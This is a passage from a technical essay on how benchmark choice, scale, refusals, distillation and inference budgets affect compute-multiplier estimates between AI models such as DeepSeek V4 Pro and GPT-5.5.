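| P to Q, matching scores | 10 | 10 |
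| P to Q, one average slope | 10 | 18 |
| Q to R, extending the family's last segment | 10 | 25 |

P and Q each match a member of the family, so the multiplier between them is 10 on both scales. The average slope on the squared scale is 40 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the family gained 50 points between P's level and Q's. Using the average slope therefore gives a multiplier of 10^(50/40), or about 18, instead of 10. R scores above every member of the family, so its effective compute depends on how the researcher extends the curve, and the choice of scale affects that extension.

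The spacing of the scale also has some effect on the estimate for a model that scores between two family members. For a model that scores 25 on the original scale, linear interpolation against log compute gives an effective compute of 3.2e24 FLOP on that scale and 2.8e24 FLOP on the squared scale. The order of the scores shows only that the true value is between 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP. Training more models in the family would narrow this range.

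For the same reason, the objection does not apply to the controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Rescaling the loss would not change the Transformer's gains over the LSTM, which were 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower one. Because the two gains differ, no rescaling could give both architectures straight lines with the same slope k. Such lines would be the same horizontal distance apart at every level of performance.

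This argument applies only to stretching a finished scale. Switching to a different curve when fitting the scale can change the order of the models. Suppose one model scores 80% and 50% on two equally hard benchmarks, and another scores 66% on both. The second model is ahead by 66 to 65 if a researcher averages the percentages, but the first is ahead by 0.69 to 0.66 if the researcher converts each score to log odds before averaging. Matching would then also reverse their order in effective compute.

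For real models, the limited range of the reference family is the bigger problem. In the September ECI data, GPT-4's score of 126.2 falls between those of the Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, at about 125.5 and 129. If these scores are accurate, GPT-4's effective compute in that family is between about 6e24 and 4e25 FLOP, however the scale is stretched. GPT-4's 90% interval extends beyond both Llama scores, so even this range is uncertain. GPT-5 scored 150, above every Llama model, so matching shows only that its effective compute is more than 4e25 FLOP. Any precise Llama multiplier between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between today's leading models, therefore depends on the spacing of the scale.

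Lewis accepts that effective compute gives meaningful ratios of algorithmic efficiency, but points out that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable. A compute multiplier doesn't depend on capability growing in proportion to compute, because it describes how much compute a recipe would need, not how much better the result would be.

### Whether scores reflect ability or size

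Even if the models are in the right order, a benchmark score has to measure the ability people care about, a property called construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared two ways of estimating abilities from benchmark results, using models from a public leaderboard and tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems.

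Psychologists use latent-factor models to explain people's scores on many tests through a few hidden abilities. When Kearns applied one to AI models, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for parameter count, because the method ignores model size. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues relate performance to scale but don't account for measurement error. According to Kearns, the capabilities they extract are also hard to interpret and overfitted to the benchmarks used.

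Kearns combined the two methods in a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences a few abilities and those abilities determine the scores, allowing for error. With complexity accounted for, this model fitted the data better than the latent-factor model did, and the factor that had stood in for size disappeared. The structured model also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

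A strong relationship between scores and size is useful for building a reference curve. When models in a family are trained on similar amounts of text, compute rises with size, so scores that correlate with one will also correlate with the other. Ruan and colleagues found that their main combination of scores rises linearly with log compute, which may partly reflect the same pattern.

Comparing different training recipes is harder, because two models with the same size and training compute can differ only in the part of their scores that scale doesn't explain. When scale explains most of the variation in scores, that part is small, and much of it may be measurement error. So the fact that one family's scores fall neatly along a line is weak evidence that the same scores rank different developers' recipes correctly.

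## How the choice of tests and uneven skills change the multiplier

Even with a fixed reference family, the compute multiplier between two models depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's own test suite, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

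Two months of progress is equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute, and eight months to about 9 times, given the yearly gain of 0.55 capability units and the average slope of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

### One pair of models on nine benchmarks

CAISI published scores for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks. Most of the scores come from its July report, which gives them to one decimal place. We can convert each pair of scores into a multiplier by assuming a hypothetical reference family of models that triples its odds of success on every benchmark with each tenfold increase in compute.

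| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Odds ratio | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 70.5% | 5.1 | 30 |
| PortBench (software) | 43.8% | 78.0% | 4.5 | 24 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% | 4.4 | 22 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 95.7% | 98.7% | 3.4 | 13 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90.4% | 95.5% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 73.6% | 81.0% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
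| FrontierScience (science) | 73.5% | 79.0% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1% | 100% | – | – |

The multipliers range from 1 to 30. The geometric mean is 25 for the top three and 3.2 for the next five, so the same two models would look much further apart in a report that included only the top three than in one that included only the next five.

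A real family would also improve faster on some tests than on others. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP each. With one of their three datasets, loss over that range fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. Ten times the compute cut the first loss by about 20% and the second by about 29%. A rival model with a 20% lower loss on both sets of questions would have a compute multiplier of 10 in science and engineering, but only 4.7 in the humanities.

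### Why DeepSeek's lag depends on the suite

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to well-known public tests, so those scores overstate how well it handles new problems. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA and mathematics, but on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Similarly, the Chinese company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of downloadable models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

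The other explanation is that the eight months reflect a US government agency's choice of tests. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it when it released the DeepSeek results. So they can't check whether the tasks, or the software CAISI uses to run models on them, happen to suit American models. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests its prompts, software and token limits are the likely reason.

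The evidence favours CAISI's overall result. CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up. Epoch AI's index, which outsiders can inspect, also puts V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, although the two suites share some benchmarks.

But this doesn't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. The largest gap in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public. (V4 Pro's 32% there is an estimate from a subset of the challenges.) V4 Pro may instead be weaker at some kinds of work, such as long tasks with many steps.

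### Weights and scoring rules

Two evaluators can also get different multipliers from the same results by weighting them differently. The geometric mean is 6.9 if the eight usable benchmarks in the table count equally, and 9.0 if CAISI's five domains do. Counting the two halves of CTF-Archive-Diamond as separate benchmarks would raise the first mean to 8.2. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because CAISI applies its weights while fitting abilities instead of averaging multipliers.

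The treatment of refusals can matter even more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that stop it from answering some questions about sensitive subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting those refusals as failures cut its GPQA-Diamond score from 93% to 56% and moved it from second place to 94th. With the invented family above, that change divides the model's effective compute by about 150. The lower score matters to a chemist who needs answers today, but it poorly reflects what Anthropic's training achieved.

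### Tests that are too easy, or broken

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 have identical scores on PUMaC 2024, but the scores are too close to 100% to show that the models are equally good at this kind of mathematics. If we treat CAISI's standard errors as independent, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 1/9 to 9. The same calculation for PortBench gives an interval of 8 to 72, which is also wide but rules out parity.

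When scores are close to 100%, even rounding can change the multiplier substantially. CAISI's May report gave the two SMT 2025 scores as 96% and 99%. Using those rounded figures would raise the multiplier from 13 to about 19.

A benchmark can also stop being informative at scores well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in published software and checks their fixes with automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that writes correct code but has never seen the expected answers might score no higher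 than about 84%.

Some models score higher than that. CAISI measured 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in July. The extra points may come partly from skill at guessing what a faulty test will accept, or from contamination, meaning the test's questions or answers were in the training data. A multiplier based on those points would be hard to interpret.

Replacing a flawed test doesn't always help. Epoch AI's guide *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, but then estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

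### Practising for the exam

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions similar to those in the test, without showing it the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, but found that it can look like a large gain in efficiency.

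They compared 56 models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They described accuracy with the formula

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which extra compute starts to help. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of the newer models at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

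The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant questions. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on each test. If a reference family gained ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, the original leads would look like efficiency gains of 5.4x and 81x. After the extra training, both would be about 1.1x.

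Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned a question format more than they had memorised answers. The researchers first scored models on two other benchmarks by which answer text each model gave the highest probability, and newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, newer models were well ahead.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later extended the result to 24 benchmarks, with 61 models given equal practice on each. Before the practice, two benchmarks ranked an average of about 76% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.52). Afterwards, the average was about 88% (a correlation of 0.76), and a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores.

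Equal practice is harder to arrange for reasoning tests, because the result depends heavily on the training examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at problems. They began with one solved example, then had the model practise on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. When they trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

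In the reported results, versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original by 27 points on average. After this practice, the lead almost disappeared, though one model distilled from a stronger model kept its advantage.

None of these studies includes today's leading models. The largest model had 70 billion parameters in the first study and 14 billion in the second. The studies show that practice can produce a large apparent multiplier, but not how much of the gap between models such as GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro comes from practice. Outsiders also can't give a model equal practice if they can't train it.

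Whether to compare models after equal practice on the test format depends on the purpose. The score after equal practice is more informative for measuring how efficiently a training recipe turns compute into ability. Someone choosing a model to use as released should care about its score without added practice, which includes the effect of whatever its developer taught it about the format.

### Why Claude's strengths matter

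Some differences between tests reflect real differences in skill. The formula behind the ECI uses a single capability number for each model to predict its score on every benchmark. The error in each prediction, called the residual, shows whether the model did better or worse on that benchmark than its overall capability suggests. Ho and colleagues found that the formula predicts most benchmarks well, explaining 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

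SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench were exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, the method that Ruan and colleagues used. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and explained about half of the variation. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, with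 GPT-5 last.

The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. But even a small second dimension can affect a multiplier between two companies' models. Adding computer-use tests to an index would raise Claude models relative to GPT-5, and adding vision tests would lower them.

The essay gives two possible reasons why the first component is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. It is much safer to assume that a compute multiplier applies to untested tasks in the deep world, because in the contingent one a developer may not have worked on those tasks.

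Correlations between benchmarks are not enough to show whether the choice of tests changes the multiplier. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so data covering a long period produce high correlations even where current models have different strengths.

Claude's profile can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) suggested in May that the weakness in mathematics might be shrinking while the strength in software remained. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the later Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's top tier, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. A mathematics multiplier based on Opus 4.5 would be a poor measure of Anthropic's current position.

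### Looking for the same problem question by question

Schools can check whether a test question favours one group of students. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if one group finds it harder than another group with the same overall ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes applying this idea to AI models, comparing types of model instead of groups of students.

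Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for five model families on five benchmarks. In their formula, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(η + b + δ)

where η describes how well the model's abilities suit the question, b is how easy the question is, and δ is an extra advantage or disadvantage for the model's family. Suppose η + b is zero. If δ is 0.4 for one family and −0.4 for another, equally able models from the two families have a 60% and a 40% chance of answering correctly.

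Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the smallest family effects, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using models from other owners, to avoid fitting the selection to the models being ranked. They compared the result with those from 1,000 random selections of the same size.

The overall rankings hardly changed. Among pairs of models from different families, 2.5% to 4.2% switched places. But among pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% with random selections. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about the same. No family did consistently better or worse across benchmarks.

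The choice of questions therefore matters most when the compute multiplier is close to 1. Different questions could easily turn a multiplier of 1.2 into 0.8, but they are unlikely to bring a multiplier of 100 below 1.

Two models with nearly equal total scores can also differ greatly on particular skills. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models, each with 70 billion parameters, whose totals differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 questions. One was better at putting adjectives in the right order, and the other at logical deduction.

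A multiplier measured on English tests may not hold for someone who works in another language, such as Swahili. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of questions in English with that of the same questions in other languages. On average, 48% of the questions in a multilingual mathematics test and 32% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty.

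Extreme cases are rarer. *RankLLM* (2026) looked for questions whose estimated difficulty came almost entirely from one family's failures and found only 246 among 35,550. Single families therefore probably don't distort the difficulty estimates much, but a family can still be at a disadvantage on a question that other models also get wrong.

A question can show DIF without being unfair. One model family may do better on a diagram question because it reads diagrams better, and removing the question would hide that difference in skill.

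### More than one ability

If models have several separate skills, the natural step is to estimate each one. Multidimensional item response theory does this by giving every test-taker several abilities and every benchmark a weight for each:

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ might be coding and vision ability, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the benchmark depends on each, and d is its difficulty.

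This version is called compensatory because one skill can make up for another. For example, a model building a web page from a picture might have a 90% chance of managing the coding and a 20% chance of understanding the picture. Averaging the two log odds gives a 60% chance of success. A non-compensatory version, in which the model needs both skills, multiplies the probabilities and gives 18%.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tested both versions on real benchmark data. Only the compensatory version gave usable results, and it predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis index did. Its axes were labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The case for extra axes is strongest when people are among the test-takers, because most people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many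 models show the opposite pattern.

The meaning of effective compute is less clear when models are compared on several abilities. Coding and vision both improve as a reference family is scaled up, so each level of coding ability in the family comes with a particular level of vision ability. Another developer's model usually combines the two differently. It may match one member of the family in coding and another in vision, but no single member in both.

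### Thirty times in coding, half in vision

In an invented example, Model A has an effective compute of 1e25 FLOP in both coding and vision. Model B comes from a developer that cares mostly about software, and its effective compute is 3e26 FLOP in coding and 5e24 FLOP in vision. B's compute multiplier relative to A is therefore 30 in coding and 0.5 in vision.

The ordinary average of 30 and 0.5 is about 15. But if we compare A with B, the multipliers are 1/30 and 2, which average slightly more than 1, so each model seems to be ahead of the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It is the square root of 30 × 0.5, or about 3.9, and reversing the comparison gives the reciprocal, 1/3.9.

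That makes the geometric mean the better average, but the result still depends on the mix of tests:

| Tests in the suite | Multiplier of B over A |
|---|---|
| Coding only | 30 |
| Three coding, one vision | 11 |
| One of each | 3.9 |
| One coding, three vision | 1.4 |
| Vision only | 0.5 |

The average also doesn't show how much compute it would take to catch up with B. A developer using the reference recipe with 3.9 times A's effective compute would get a model ahead of B in vision and behind it in coding, each by a factor of about 7.7 in compute. To at least match B in both skills, the developer would need 30 times A's effective compute. A third model worth 3.9 times A's compute in both skills would have the same average as B, but a hospital that wanted help with X-rays should much prefer the third model.

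### When no amount of compute would be enough

Sometimes the reference family can't reach a given score with any amount of compute. Suppose its percentage score on a test is 70 − 40 × (C / 1e24)^(−0.2), where C is compute in FLOP. The family scores 30% at 1e24 FLOP and keeps improving with more compute, but never reaches 70%.

| Score to match | Compute the family needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2e25 |
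| 60% | 1.0e27 |
| 69% | 1.0e32 |
| 70% or more | no amount |

A model that scores 75% has no effective compute value in this family, so it has no multiplier over a model that has one. The same happens when a family trained only on text is given a test that requires looking at pictures. Its models would score near 25% on four-option questions at any size. More compute also wouldn't help a family answer questions about events after its training data ends.

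A combined capability score can hide the fact that a model family lacks an ability entirely. A text-only family can raise its overall score by getting better at mathematics and coding, and the conversion formula will then produce a finite multiplier between that family and a model that can process images. A reader could conclude that the family would match that model with enough compute, which is false for any task that includes an image.

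A perfect score causes a similar difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME 2025, so the formula gives it infinite odds of success, and its multiplier is blank in the table above. Such a result gives at best a lower limit on the multiplier. A score no better than guessing gives only an upper limit, because even a very small model in the family would match it.

Reporting "more than 100" or "none" is better than dropping the test, because dropping it removes the task on which the two models differ most.

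### Limiting the effect of the choice

Choosing the tests before seeing any results, as CAISI did, stops an evaluator from picking tests that give a preferred answer, but it doesn't ensure that the original choice was good. Keeping tests private makes it harder to train on the questions, but also harder for others to check the results. If a suite includes both public and private tests and reports them separately, readers can see whether the results differ.

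Reporting a separate multiplier for each domain deals more directly with uneven skills. CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on that scale and the six-month-old GPT-5.2 on the overall scale.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from that domain's tests alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch first had to add 34 for that domain.

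The earlier rate of 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute describes general scores, so it can't be used to convert those five points into a multiplier of about three. A multiplier for mathematics needs the reference family's own mathematics scores, and Epoch publishes a domain score only for models with results on at least two benchmarks in that domain. Epoch also rescales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the domain scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

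Another check is to recalculate the multiplier leaving out one benchmark at a time. For GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, the equal-weight average of 6.9 falls to 5.6 without CTF-Archive-Diamond and rises to 9.2 without PUMaC 2024. Leaving out any other benchmark gives a figure between those two. Leaving out a whole domain changes the domain-weighted average from 9.0 to between 6.7 and 11.7, depending on the domain.

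These ranges can't correct for a suite that favors one model. If an evaluator had used only the five benchmarks on which V4 Pro came closest to GPT-5.5, excluding any where GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, leaving out one at a time would give average multipliers from 2.2 to 4.3. The three remaining benchmarks give an average of 25.

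## Gains from post-training, distillation and longer thinking

A developer can improve a finished model without another large training run by teaching it to use a search engine, fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on selected examples, having it learn from a stronger model's answers, or letting it think for longer before answering. Any of these can raise benchmark scores a lot while barely changing training compute. If the multiplier is split into training FLOP and the efficiency of the training recipe, the whole gain then counts as efficiency, even if it came from another company's model or from a hundred times more computation per answer.

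### Reading a gain off published results

Davidson and colleagues based their 2023 estimates of compute-equivalent gains on published papers rather than new experiments. They searched for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It took about 1.5e22 FLOP to train, and it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1e23, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. The tools made no significant difference on translation, so the gain there is about 1.

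"More than 20" is a lower bound, since the comparison doesn't show how much larger a plain model must be to match the enhanced one. Where no enhanced model outperformed a larger plain one, the researchers either accepted a near tie as a rough estimate or estimated the gain from a curve fitted through at least three plain models.

The larger model in a pair had to be plain and to have used more training compute, and if possible the two had to share an architecture and training method. The researchers also had rules for choosing among the pairs that met these conditions:

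- If a paper had several plain baselines, they used the strongest.
- If the smaller model had other enhancements too, they dropped the pair.
- If a paper tried several amounts of fine-tuning data, they used the largest.
- If a paper repeated a test with settings that didn't affect the gain, they picked one arbitrarily.

For each benchmark, they kept the remaining pair with the highest gain. The table gives one or two examples of each type of enhancement.

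| Type | Example | Gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1x |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Scaffolding (software that runs the model in a loop) | LATS, a programming agent | over 10 on a coding test | none | 80x |
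| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1x |
| Data | InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1x |

Keeping the highest gain makes sense if the scores are exact, because the highest of several lower bounds is the most informative. If the scores are noisy, it tends to select results that are high by chance. Suppose an enhancement has a true gain of 5, and plain models gain ten points for each tenfold increase in compute. The enhanced model should then score three points below a plain model with ten times its compute. If each score has a standard error of three points, the enhanced model will still outscore the plain one about 24% of the time, and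 the method will then record a gain of "more than 10". With four independent pairs, the chance of at least one such result is about two in three.

The rule also favours pairs in which the larger model was weak for its size. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla study recommends. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models they expected to be better trained, the gains on seven benchmarks fell to between 1.2 and 2. The new tests also involved less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop. On an eighth benchmark, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

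A huge gain can mean only that extra training compute does little to raise scores on a particular test. Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, had a gain of 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, when Davidson and colleagues extrapolated PaLM's scores with a straight line. Letting Minerva answer many times and submit its most common answer raised the gain to 1.2 million. On the easier word problems of GSM8K, the gain was 5 with a single answer and 6 with the most common one. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They are less confident in any single number than in the overall pattern, which is that cheap enhancements often match a several-fold increase in training compute on the tasks they suit.

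### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher" model's full set of probabilities for each next token. Many people now also use the word for training on text the teacher generated, which requires access only to that text.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects evidence on how much compute distillation saves. In one case, DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Ordinary Qwen models would have needed several times more pre-training compute to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to match their scores on MATH.

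| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's MATH score but scores only nine points above random guessing on GPQA. This is plausibly because GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge, and a small model can store less of it.

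There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an openly released model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, which at equal size means a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of a few across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on a narrow set. It also warns that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks.

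Even on mathematics, the gain isn't always large. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model then scored between 12% and 16% on MATH, compared with 11% after training on questions and final answers alone. The gain on GSM8K was much larger. Worked solutions raised the score from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while final answers alone raised it to only 3%. However, the starting score may have been so low partly because the model didn't answer in the expected format. If so, a multiplier calculated from that score would be far too high.

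### Who pays for the teacher

The gain from distillation depends on whether the teacher model's training compute is counted. The table of enhancements lists a gain of about 10 for learning from a larger model's explanations. That figure comes from Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that roughly matched ChatGPT after training on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training Orca took about 8e22 FLOP, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took roughly ten times as much. They also cite an estimate of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4. Counting all of that compute toward Orca would reduce the gain from about 10 to about 0.04.

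Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the possible ways to count. With the usual approximations for the cost of running and training a model, their formula is

total compute = 6 N_S D_S + a × 2 N_T D_S + b × 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher to produce predictions for the student, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Setting a or b to 0 leaves out the corresponding term.

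In an invented example, a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens. Its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The student performs as well as a model trained with 3e21 FLOP and no teacher.

| Costs counted | Total compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6e20 | 5 |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 2.6e21 | 1.2 |
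| Student's training and teacher's training | 1.26e22 | 0.24 |
| All three | 1.46e22 | 0.21 |

If 20 such students train on the same stored predictions, each one's share of the teacher's compute is 7e20 FLOP, and the gain becomes 2.3.

Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the teacher's training compute and used the teacher for only one student, ordinary training always gave a better model for the same total compute. When the teacher already existed, distillation gave a better model until student compute reached a threshold that grew with the student's size, beyond which ordinary training caught up. The gain from distillation therefore depends on scale even when the teacher's training compute isn't counted. A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, because a student learns less from a teacher that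 is too far ahead of it.

Smaller studies also find that distillation's measured efficiency depends on whether the teacher's resource use is counted. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), counting only the compute used to run the teacher made distillation less compute-efficient than ordinary training for two of three teacher sizes. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal for energy and finds distillation competitive only when several students or training runs reuse the teacher's output.

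The gain also depends on the baseline. Worked reasoning is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer, so a developer who trains on it could have spent the same compute on a larger student. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared the two choices at equal compute, using one teacher with its reasoning mode switched on or off. Ordinary answers were the best choice, or close to it, in most cases. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Distillation seems to need much less compute than reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer's report that distillation took about a tenth of the chip time and gave better results.

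The compute used to train another developer's teacher model can reasonably be left out when comparing how well two developers use their own chips, provided the omission is disclosed. But an estimate of the compute needed to build the student from scratch must include the teacher's in full. Teacher compute can also go uncounted when a company distils from its own models. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into the final training runs of released models. The rest included experiments and the generation of synthetic training data, so a published figure for a final run can leave out the compute used for the company's own teacher model.

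### A score is a curve over spending

Most models released since late 2024 can reason at length before answering, and agents can work for millions of tokens, running code and correcting mistakes. Their scores therefore depend on how long the evaluator lets them run.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average improvement over the score at the top of each benchmark's usual budget range.

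| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

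Some of these gains would be smaller in ordinary use. In half the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On most of the benchmarks, a run also counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so later changing a right answer to a wrong one did not lower the score.

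In a note of July 2026, METR reviewed ways to reduce such a curve to one number:

| Measure | When it breaks down |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Scores are still rising at that budget |
| Score where the curve flattens | The curve never flattens |
| Spending needed for a fixed score | A model can't reach that score |
| Score minus the cost of getting it | People disagree about what a point is worth |

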